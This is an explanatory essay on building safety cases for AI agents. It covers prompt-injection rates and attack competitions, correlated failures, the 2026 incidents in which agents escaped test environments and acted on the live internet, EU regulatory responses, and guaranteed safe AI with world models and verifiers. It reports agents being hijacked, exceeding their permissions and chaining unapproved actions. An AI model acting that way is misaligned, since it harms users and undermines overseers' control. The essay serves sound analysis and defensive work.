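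Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that no training set can cover every situation, partly because new situations keep arising after training. In his example, a robot learns to make coffee on an otherwise empty table. If somebody later puts a vase there, the robot's training gives it no way to tell whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. The booking agent would face the same kind of ambiguity if the cheapest fare came with a paid membership that the user would have to cancel within a month, because "up to €1,500" doesn't settle whether the user would want that.

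Plaut proposes that the agent recognise when a situation is unfamiliar, then ask for help or act cautiously. Pausing before payment is a good fallback state for the booking agent, since it usually causes little more than a delay. Recognising when to pause is the hard part. Plaut and his collaborators studied this in a video game where the player must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. They then let agents hand control to a mentor when uncertain. Every method of deciding when to hand over had moderate success at best, and some established methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random.

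### How often hostile content misleads agents

In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in material that an agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them instead of the user's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such attacks particularly difficult to defend against because they arrive in content "outside the user's or developer's control". The risk to a user depends on how often the agent encounters injected instructions and how often it follows them.

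Researchers have begun to measure how often agents would encounter prompt injection. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses collected in October 2025 and confirmed instructions aimed at AI systems on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages in a million. An agent that reads 40 pages chosen at random would have about a 1 in 3,100 chance of opening at least one such page.

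The researchers then took 100 different examples and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, presenting each page in four formats. In these 5,200 runs, small open models followed the planted instruction 4.2% of the time, large open models 1.2%, and medium-sized open models and closed commercial models 0.6%. Some of the rates are low because long page formats overloaded some models before they could produce a usable summary, not because those models resisted the instruction. Combining the 0.6% figure with the chance of meeting such a page gives about two misled agents per million trips.

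That estimate could be far too low, because attackers don't choose pages at random. Someone who wants to mislead AI agents that book travel will write pages about hotels in Lisbon. The search also looked for known English phrasings, so it missed disguised instructions and any that a site shows only to AI agents. But many of the instructions it found were not attempts to harm users. Some site owners wanted to protect their data or detect bots. Air travel sites also had comparatively few such instructions. Summarising a page differs from booking a trip, and the researchers did not test whether a planted instruction would affect an agent's later actions.

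The second quantity, how often an agent obeys, differs when skilled people try to fool the agent. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios included online shopping, software development and booking systems. To succeed, an attempt usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without revealing it in its reply to the user. About 3.2% of attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

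Participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their attack success rates as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability in a single exchange, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. But real attackers can try many times. During the competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of levelling off. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success.

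*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models, found much higher rates. Attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average. Among the models the paper singles out, the rate ranged from 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. An agent that resists an attack can still fail at its assigned task. A travel agent, for example, might keep the user's passport details safe but fail to book the hotel. Haiku's score for completing its assigned tasks fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack.

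Developers have made progress in protecting agents from prompt injection. VentureBeat reported a hijacking rate of about 31% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser test with 129 web environments, before the company's safeguards engaged. The Decoder reports that attacks on browser agents using its successor, Claude Opus 5, failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists resistance to prompt injection among the largest safety gains in Opus 5's agentic work.

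By the rule of three, zero failures in 129 independent scenarios gives a 95% upper bound of about 2.3% on the failure rate. That bound applies only to attacks like those tested. Measured rates range from zero to over 40% because they depend on the attackers' skill and the tasks as well as the model, so a developer can't simply copy one into a safety case.

### Surroundings that adapt and copies that fail together

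Website owners and attackers respond to agents, unlike a solar storm, which doesn't get stronger when engineers thicken a spacecraft's shielding. Khodayari and colleagues describe their results as the beginning of an adaptation cycle between agents and the sites they visit. They cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious instructions on the web in February 2026 than in November 2025.

Much of this adaptation will be legal, and some won't be hostile. A hotel that gets half its bookings through agents has good reason to write its pages for them, as hotels already do for search engines. If every hotel learns which phrases agents favour, those phrases no longer help an agent tell a good hotel from a bad one. A developer who tested the agent on last year's pages would then have tested it in an environment that no longer exists. This is distribution shift caused by the agents themselves,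 as when drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars.

Gray Swan responds by repeating its competition with new attackers and scenarios. It had held the competition six times by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. These changes keep the results more relevant than a fixed list of old attacks would, though each round still tests only the attacks its participants thought of.

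Copies of the same model can also fail together. Suppose a company's agent makes 100,000 bookings a day and gets one in 100,000 badly wrong. If the errors are independent, about one user a day has a ruined trip, and the company soon notices. Suppose instead that all the errors come from misleading pages on a popular booking site, which appear on one day in 1,000 and ruin 1,000 users' trips each time. The average error rate is the same, but the company has a 90% chance of seeing no errors in the first 100 days.

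After those 100 days and 10 million clean bookings, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the error rate at 3 in 10 million. The true rate is 33 times as high. The rule requires independent trials, but bookings made on the same day were not independent, so there were really only 100 trials, one for each day. A car fleet tested during a mild winter has the same problem.

Using several companies' models would help less than it seems, because the same attack can defeat more than one of them. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and across several model families. Ariane 5's backup unit had the same weakness, since the input that defeated the main unit also defeated the backup.

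### Unknown faults in the internet's own software

The software that runs websites can contain serious faults for years before anyone finds them. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, which many websites used to encrypt their traffic. The flaw had been in released versions for two years, and it let outsiders read parts of a server's memory. Within days, someone used it to take about 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency.

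If 70% of hotel websites use PHP, a programming language that a large share of websites use, an agent that visits three of them at random has a 97% chance of relying on PHP at least once. A critical flaw in PHP could let an attacker take over a genuine hotel's website, change what agents read there and collect whatever they submit. Restricting the agent to approved sites doesn't prevent this, because the hotel's site is still on the list. Flaws in widely used software therefore weaken the control basis as well as the knowledge basis.

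Spacecraft designers also find errors in their models of the environment, as SpaceX did when the air proved denser than predicted. The density of air doesn't depend on who knows about it, but a software flaw can become much more dangerous the day someone publishes it, because attackers can use it before every site has installed the fix.

### What the developer governs

The developer decides which version of the model runs, which tools it has, what it may do without asking, and what the logs record. In the trip example, these controls are the card limit, the isolated viewer and a rule that the user must approve any payment. They control the agent rather than the internet, and mostly lower P(harm given not A), the chance of harm when an environmental assumption has failed.

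Controls on AI agents can fail. In summer 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left test environments and reached outside organisations' systems. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), counted 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a separate test. AISI stresses that this was not an escape, because it had deliberately allowed internet access. It had also turned off some safety filters, so the count doesn't show how often products on sale would take such actions.

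AISI's account shows that a control can become outdated without anyone changing it. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch this test as it ran, so its general security monitoring alerted staff. They stopped the runs within about an hour and have found no resulting real-world harm. They will now have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

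Permissions that apply to one action at a time leave another gap. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that worked alone for very long periods and sometimes took steps that looked acceptable individually but led to an outcome nobody would have approved. The company added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user. For the travel agent, such a monitor might detect that five small charges, each within the rules, together pay for a hotel the user never asked for.

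The developer doesn't control the websites, the other agents or the user's aims. A request for a room in the same hotel as a named person could come from a colleague or a stalker, and the booking would look the same. Another company's chatbot may negotiate honestly one week and press agents to buy extras the next, after an update.

Ships share a set of rules for avoiding collisions, the COLREGs. The web's nearest equivalent is robots.txt, a file in which a site owner states which pages automated visitors may open. Khodayari and colleagues cite evidence that AI agents don't consistently follow these files. Robots.txt also covers only access, so it can't help resolve a disagreement between two agents over the price of a room.

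### The European inquiry and the research exemption

Governments can make developers control their agents better, but the law may not cover every stage of development. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already in talks with the two companies about the summer's incidents two days before that date.

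Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the European Commission's AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests covered external evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. On 9 October the Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific advisers on incidents in which developers lost control of models.

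Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales, but it has not found that either company broke the law.

The companies' lawyers may not need to argue about how well the test environments worked, because the Act exempts research, testing and development. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, as saying the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing. He considers it a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development.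 A Commission official quoted in the same article, however, says the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market.

If Scannell is right, the Act doesn't cover the stage at which developers know least about a new model. On the official's reading, it partly covers that stage, but only after something has gone wrong. The Act would then work like the discipline that flag states impose on ships' officers, which may deter carelessness but can't stop a particular collision.

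The Act also relies on companies to report what happened. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission received a report about OpenAI agents taking over a dormant public website, but would not say when the report arrived. The date matters because the law requires companies to report such incidents without undue delay.

### What developers can learn from wide use

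Agents have some advantages over spacecraft and ships. Nobody can send a mechanic to a probe near the Sun, but a developer that discovers a dangerous booking error can switch off payments for every copy of its agent within hours. Because the copies are alike, they fail together, but the developer can also correct them together. The developer can't update other people's websites, though. The maintainers of a language such as PHP can publish a fix for everyone, but it protects a website only after somebody installs it.

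Many errors are also reversible. US rules generally require airlines to hold a fare or allow free cancellation for 24 hours when a passenger books at least a week ahead, and a cardholder can dispute a fraudulent charge. A developer can therefore let the agent make refundable bookings alone and require approval for the rest, but this doesn't help once a passport number has reached a criminal, because that disclosure can't be undone.

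Developers can use logs to see which pages an agent read before a bad booking, then run a new version on saved copies of those pages. NASA has only one Parker Solar Probe, so it could not have learned from repeated failures near the Sun. A popular agent could make more bookings in a week than the number of spacecraft ever launched, and developers could learn from its many small mistakes.

During limited internal use of a long-running model, OpenAI staff saw unwanted behaviour that their existing tests had missed, so they paused access and built new tests from the incidents. The company found that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. It also replayed a small set of earlier sessions with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. Reviewers judged the actions that the safeguards missed to be of low severity. In the several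 weeks after OpenAI restored access, it saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

This is good evidence that developers can learn from use. It is weaker evidence of how safe the model became, because OpenAI gives no failure rates and because it improved the model, its monitoring and users' oversight at about the same time. The new tests also came from failures that staff had noticed. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that developers must be able to pause a model or return to an earlier version.

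### What evidence would settle the question of rare, severe harm

Suppose an agent books a million trips a day for 30 days with no severe harm recorded. If the trips were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1 in 10 million on the rate of severe harm. That is a far stronger result than any ship trial has produced. Whether it supports a safety claim depends partly on how many severe errors the developer would have noticed.

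Let d be the fraction of severe errors that come to light, n the number of trips, and p the true rate. Each trip then has a chance of p × d of producing an error that someone notices, so if nobody notices any,

p ≤ 3 / (n × d).

With n at 30 million, the bound is 1 in 10 million if the developer finds every severe error, but only 1 in a million if it finds a tenth of them. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, successful attacks generally left no sign in what the user saw, so a low d is plausible. Developers could measure d by planting realistic errors in their logs and counting how many the reviewers catch. They could also compare the logs with complaints and disputed card payments to find errors that look normal in the logs.

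It would also help to know how much failures cluster. If developers published the date, model version and website for each incident, outside researchers could work out whether a million trips amounted to a million independent trials or only a few hundred. A single fault that affected a thousand users in one day would count as one event for this purpose, but the harm to each user would still count when measuring damage.

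The most informative test would be a series of predictions. Before each new release, the developer would publish the rates of minor and moderate harm it expects, based on earlier use and new attacks. Outside auditors would compare the forecasts with what happened. If the forecasts held through several releases, and through the discovery of a serious flaw in widely used web software, that would be good reason to apply evidence from one version to the next. If they failed whenever attackers changed tactics, the record would support claims only about the recent past.

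Even accurate forecasts of minor harm wouldn't show that severe harm is rare. Counting hotel bookings with the wrong dates, for example, does little to help estimate the chance that an agent hands thousands of passports to a criminal. To estimate severe harm from minor harm, investigators would need to show that severe incidents usually start as smaller problems that the logs record, and that stopping those problems lowers the severe rate. A few severe incidents with no earlier warning would be strong evidence against this approach.

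Some harms are so serious that the acceptable rate is too low to measure. If the limit were one disaster in a billion trips, showing that an agent met it would take more than eight years at a million trips a day, and the developer would replace the model many times before then. The evidence has to come mainly from something other than counting trips, such as proof that the agent has no tool that could cause the disaster, or a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the agent's actions affect its surroundings.

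## Can the world be modelled well enough to guarantee an AI's safety?

Engineers use world models to support claims about conditions they can't reproduce in a test, such as the temperatures a spacecraft will meet over a whole mission. Dalrymple and colleagues want the developers of powerful AI to do the same, by writing down how an AI's actions can affect its surroundings and then proving that the effects stay within agreed limits. This family of methods is called guaranteed safe AI. If it works, it covers situations nobody has tested, which no amount of successful use can do.

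### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe system adds three parts to the AI. A world model predicts the effects of a given AI output. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to check the output against the specification, and produces a certificate that outsiders can audit.

For the booking agent, "never submit a payment above €1,500" concerns only what the agent sends, so a verifier could check it without a world model. "Never leave the traveller without a room" also depends on what hotels do, so the verifier needs a model of how hotels behave. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where it can't predict exactly, it should allow for too many possible outcomes rather than too few.

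Nobody needs to understand the AI's internal workings, because the verifier checks only the AI's outputs. NASA's engineers similarly checked Claude's drive plans by running them through a virtual copy of the rover. A proof covers more than a simulation does, because it applies to every case the world model allows and not only to the cases somebody runs.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if developers succeeded in building it. The table illustrates their levels with a warehouse robot.

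| Level | World model | Warehouse robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data | The robot has learned from past deliveries |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box | A neural network predicts where workers will walk |
| 2 | A learned program that weighs many possible explanations of how the world works, which testers compare with explanations from human experts | The program gives enough weight to published models of how crowds move |
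| 3 | Explanations that human experts have fully audited | Specialists have approved every rule about how workers and forklifts move |
| 4 | A model with a proof that it is a sound simplification of physical laws | A proof connects the robot's stopping distance to the laws of motion |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | The software never commands a speed above 1.5 metres per second |

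A system can mix levels, with a stronger model of its own machinery than of the people around it.

Engineers have built some world models by hand, but Dalrymple and colleagues concede that this may not be possible when an AI deals directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. A computer would then have to produce the model. A language model could write it as a program that people can read, though the program's predictions might be poor. Alternatively, a learning system could weigh many theories against the data, but learned models often give wrong predictions with high confidence in unfamiliar situations. Weighing every possible theory exactly would solve this in principle, but the calculation is usually too large for any computer, so researchers have to approximate it.

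### Allowing for people without predicting them

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that an accurate and readable model of human behaviour would itself be a form of artificial general intelligence. They propose describing a set of things each person might do and requiring the safety proof to hold for all of them, so that the model doesn't have to predict which one the person will choose.

Suppose the warehouse robot moves at 1.5 metres per second and takes half a second to stop. The model assumes nothing about where workers are going, only that none of them moves faster than 2 metres per second. While the robot stops, it and a worker can close the gap between them by at most

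(1.5 + 2) × 0.5 = 1.75 metres.

If the robot always brakes when somebody comes within 1.75 metres, it will be stationary before they touch, whatever the worker intends.

A worker who runs at 5 metres per second is outside the set, so the proof no longer applies. The designers could raise the assumed limit to 5 metres per second, which increases the braking distance to 3.25 metres. In a busy warehouse somebody may always be that close, in which case the robot would hardly ever move. Widening the set makes the assumption more likely to be true but the system less useful.

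A model of physical movement can often cover what people might do without forcing the verifier to block every action, because people have a top speed. There is no comparable limit on what someone might do after reading a message. If the model allows for every possible reaction, some of those reactions will be harmful, and the verifier will have to block every message.

### How small errors in the model add up

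Even a small ε, the chance that the model is wrong at any one step, soon weakens the guarantee. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000 steps, the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

A model that is right 99.9% of the time therefore supports only a 37% guarantee over 1,000 steps, which an agent acting once a second completes in 17 minutes. For a 99% guarantee over 10,000 steps, the model has to be far better:

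(1 − ε)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.99, so ε = 1 − 0.99^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.000001005,

or about one in a million. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence takes about three million independent steps without a modelling error, or 35 days at one step a second. That is practical in a warehouse whose layout and routines stay the same. On the web, sites and attackers may adapt to the agent before the 35 days are over.

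Multiplying the probabilities for each step assumes that the chance of an error at each step is at most ε even when the model has been right at every earlier step. Independent errors meet this condition, but others may not. Suppose the model leaves out a maintenance shutdown that happens exactly once in every 1,000 steps, at an unpredictable moment. The chance of a shutdown at any one step is 0.001, so the formula gives a 37% chance that the model is right for all 1,000 steps. But the shutdown is certain to happen during those steps, so the actual chance is zero.

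A weaker bound avoids the problem. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the model is right for all n steps with probability at least

1 − nε,

however the errors are related. For the shutdown this gives 1 − 1,000 × 0.001 = 0, which is correct. For a 99% guarantee over 10,000 steps it requires ε = 0.000001, almost the same as before, so when the total risk is small the safer formula costs very little.

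Both bounds can also be much too pessimistic. If the model has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a mistake that affects every step, and is otherwise always right, the guarantee holds for all 1,000 steps with probability 99.9%.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting the AI run for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. With ε = 0.001, a ten-step run has a 99% guarantee, but over a hundred such runs the guarantee falls back to 37% unless somebody corrects the model between runs. If a monitor that compares the model's predictions with events caught nine errors in ten before they did any harm, the effective ε would fall to 0.0001, and the guarantee for 1,000 steps would rise to 90%.

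### Incomplete rules and unmeasured conditions

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple's co-author Nora Ammann, answers objections from Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds.

Dickson argued in 2024 that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of rules to base a proof on, so any proof about an AI in the physical world would be about a severely simplified version of that world. He gave the example of engineers who used formal verification on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. This guaranteed that its software was free of certain faults, but not that the landing would succeed. He also objected that rules are not enough without detailed measurements of the starting conditions, which for many of the worst threats would include the state of human bodies and brains.

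Ammann replies that a model can be true without being exact. A model that puts a machine's temperature below 50 °C is correct at both 20 °C and 49 °C, and it may be precise enough for the proof. Starting conditions can be inexact too. If the machine starts below 25 °C and its heater is too weak to add 25 degrees, engineers don't have to measure anything more precisely.

This approach works as long as small uncertainties stay small. If an uncertainty of one millimetre in an object's position doubles at every step, it grows to about a metre after ten steps and a kilometre after twenty, which is too wide a bound to be useful. Ammann accepts this limit. The approach suits fields that scientists understand well and where chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

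The two sides disagree most sharply about biology. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds discusses a proposal that machines for making DNA should have to prove each sequence safe for humans. He thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann answers that, to show a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to show that no pairing of a protein in the virus with a protein on the surface of human cells lets the virus in. This wouldn't require simulating a whole body. Some useful gene therapies would fail the test too, but the errors would be on the safe side.

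Checking pairs of proteins is far more manageable than simulating a body, though Ammann acknowledges that the wider system of defences built on these checks is beyond current capabilities. The specification is also too narrow, because even perfect checks would miss sequences that do harm without entering a human cell, for instance by killing crops.

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that any specification of an ambiguous idea such as "harm" is necessarily incomplete. Young also reports a proof that even simple forms of an AI checking its own meaning are NP-complete, which makes them intractable in general. This second result is less damaging to guaranteed safe AI than the first, because a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, and here the AI has to supply the proof while the verifier only checks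 it. Young proposes enforcing limits physically, whatever the software does.

Steve Omohundro, another of Dalrymple's co-authors, takes a similar approach in a comment on Ammann's reply. He says the DNA proposal never required a machine to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would refuse all others. Like the short list of acne treatments in Utah, this relies mainly on control. It needs a much smaller world model, covering the synthesis machine and ways of tampering with it, but the board still has to know which sequences belong on the list.

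### Moving the problem into the world model

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, objects more generally in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that developers who prove an AI safe relative to a world model still have to convince others that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly whether it would.

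He is right that some risk remains. In the risk formula, a proof can bring P(harm given A) down to almost nothing, but it doesn't change P(not A), the chance that the world model is wrong. Moving the problem from the AI to the world model is still worthwhile if the model is easier to check. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Similarly, a robot's stopping distance is easier to check than its vision system. A world model of the internet isn't easier to check, because a full model of what a booking agent might meet would have to include other companies' AI agents, which may be as complicated as the agent under test.

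In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates discuss well-understood, closed settings when considering whether the method is feasible, but the dangers of near-future AI when explaining why it matters. He doubts anyone can find sets of possible behaviour that are both true and narrow enough to be useful. He also thinks monitoring for errors would be pointless if the guarantee were real.

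His point about monitoring is the weakest, because the guarantee was always conditional on the world model. Ammann describes a design that makes use of this, in which a capable but untrusted controller does the work and a simple, cautious one is ready to take over. Before each step, the verifier checks only that the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety from wherever the next couple of steps might lead. If the check fails, the cautious controller takes over immediately. The proof then has to cover only those next steps, though it still relies on the model to determine which states are recoverable. A booking agent's verifier would have to block the release of a passport number to an unknown site, since no controller can get it back.

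Ammann also proposes a way to stop an AI from hiding something harmful in an answer that passes the check. The verifier would require proof that the answer is correct and that no other answer is. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so its choice would carry at most one bit of information. This might work for a mathematical problem with a single solution, but it can't work for a conversation, where many replies are acceptable.

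### Does a dangerous AI show that good models are possible?

Dalrymple and colleagues have another answer to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which it could do only if the world were predictable enough to plan in. They think it reasonable to assume that people could then build accurate enough models too. This follows only if people can access what the AI knows and that knowledge is enough to rule out harm.

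*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence that people could extract an agent's knowledge of its environment. It proves that anyone who can query a sufficiently capable agent can reconstruct a model of its environment from its choices, without looking inside the agent.

Suppose investigators want to know how often a robot slips when it crosses a wet floor. They let it choose between two goals, slipping at most 10 times in the next 100 crossings or slipping more than 10 times, and its first action shows which it has chosen. A competent robot chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. The investigators repeat the choice with 11, 12 and so on in place of 10. If the robot switches from "more than" to "at most" at about 20, its chance of slipping on each crossing is about 20%.

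The error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where P is the true probability, n is the number of sub-goals the agent can pursue in sequence, and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, an event that happens half the time has an error of at most about 0.07. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the error can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. The extracted model could leave the event out altogether. To guarantee an estimate within 10% of the true value, the agent would have to be this competent at goals with some 222,000 sub-goals.

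Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not need to learn rare events. This is a serious limitation for a safety case, because rare events account for most of the harm that a safety case has to rule out.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can observe its whole environment, and that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed probabilities. Every state must be reachable from every other, so the theorem doesn't cover irreversible harm. Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) keeps the other assumptions but extends the proof to agents that see only part of their environment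 and agents that act partly at random, though the model recovered from a partly random agent is less accurate. An agent that deliberately gave misleading answers would also fall outside the theorem, because it would no longer be competent at the goals the investigators set.

Even complete access to what the AI knows might not be enough to guarantee its safety. A burglar needs to know about just one broken latch, while the owner of a building with 50 windows has to be right about all of them. If each inspection is 99% reliable and the errors are independent, the owner has about a 60% chance of getting every window right. An AI with a harmful aim could likewise choose steps whose results it can predict, and change course when something goes wrong. Its success would show that one route was predictable, not that people can model every route to harm.

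A verifier that forbids whole classes of action reduces what the world model has to cover, because the model no longer needs to predict the effects of those actions. Each restriction replaces knowledge with control, however, and takes away some of what the AI could usefully do.

Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a benefit because unstated assumptions can cause failures. The Ariane 5 rocket, for example, broke up partly because a specification omitted its planned trajectory.

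### Longer proofs and a broken assumption

The verifier is the part of guaranteed safe AI that has improved most. Around the time of Ammann's reply, AI systems' success rate had risen from 26% to 63% in a year on miniF2F, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. In November 2025 Hubert and colleagues described olympiad-level formal reasoning by AI in *Nature*, in a paper Ammann cites in *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann now wants tools for proofs that could be several orders of magnitude larger than any so far.

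Proofs of that size are too long for anyone to read carefully, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a formal proof, so people only need to understand the checker. In 2024, their proposal seemed to need a great deal of expert labour, much of which AI can now do.

Proofs about software have also held up in practice. Ammann cites a US military research programme in which attackers tried and failed to break formally verified components on real systems, including a helicopter. A theorem about prime numbers needs no world model because mathematicians define the numbers exactly, but a proof about a power grid is only as reliable as its description of the grid and of the people who might attack it.

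The failure of HAWK, a digital signature scheme for confirming who sent a message, shows how such a description can be wrong. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), an international team that included Leo Ducas designed HAWK to resist future quantum computers. Its security depended on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular arrangements of points in many dimensions. Researchers had already proved that finding a certain kind of hidden symmetry efficiently would allow an attack, but they didn't know whether this was possible.

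The cryptographic scheme HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years as a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK that could be used to attack it. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in lattice cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to reach their intended strength. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the HAWK team confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, a day after Anthropic published the attack.

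Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery did no harm. But suppose a company had proved its messaging system secure on the assumption that breaking the smallest version of HAWK takes 2⁶⁴ operations. The proof would still pass a computer check today, but the system would be insecure. Dalrymple and colleagues count assumptions about what attackers can't do as part of the world model, so this would be a modelling error of the kind Hatfield-Dodds warned about.

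One broken scheme is not enough to estimate how often reviewed assumptions fail, but it does weaken expert review as evidence. Two years of review showed what human experts could find, and future attackers will have AI, so the distribution of attackers will shift. Designers can use the same AI to test their assumptions before anyone relies on them, and in this case the US selection process worked as intended. Anthropic also released code that carries out the attack, which made the AI's knowledge public. Claude's other main result, a faster attack on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, was harder to confirm. Claude found it in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

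### A change of plan in Britain

The Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) aims to put these ideas into practice. It originally planned to show that powerful AI could do valuable work behind a verifier, and to build international support for deploying it only in that way. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that Dalrymple dropped the programme's plan to develop specialised AI for the task. General models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

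By May 2026 the programme had also changed its aim. Ammann, now its director, writes that timely international agreement on verifiers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Verifying the software that an AI might attack is easier than verifying everything the AI might do, because engineers can design that software for verification from the start and much of its behaviour depends on code they can read.

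Ammann also expects that, as proofs grow, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions behind them, which people will have to audit carefully. Hatfield-Dodds takes a similar position, but Ammann regards the audit as a job for better tools. The programme is funding tools that look for hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

### World models that an agent learns

Many AI researchers now use "world model" more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the term as surprisingly ambiguous, because people apply it to video generators and learned simulators as well as to models for planning. A video generator is at best a level 1 model on Dalrymple's scale. It may help a robot to plan, but it doesn't include a list of assumptions that an auditor could check.

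*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) sets out a research agenda for learned models that a verifier can analyse. As the agent learns, it would build a simplified model of its surroundings and estimate how far that model departs from reality. In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor finds a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has rarely been there and hasn't seen the forklifts that use it, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified.

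Some of the components exist. Researchers can learn world models with a measurable error, so they can estimate a model's accuracy instead of guessing it. Safe policy improvement keeps a set of models that fit the data and accepts a change in the agent's behaviour only if it is an improvement under every model. But Delgrange notes that this method needs a lot of data and doesn't scale to general environments. Delgrange also notes that existing estimates of model error often assume the agent has explored everywhere or that its data won't change.

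For unfamiliar situations, Delgrange proposes that a language model write a new world model as a short program. A verifier would check the program for contradictions and return counterexamples, which the language model would use to revise it. This process could quickly remove logical errors, but it can't reveal the forklifts, because a program that omits them may still be consistent. The agent still has to observe its environment to find them. Delgrange accepts that current methods for verifying an agent as it learns rest on assumptions that fail in open-ended settings, where guarantees matter most.

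### What a convincing demonstration would involve

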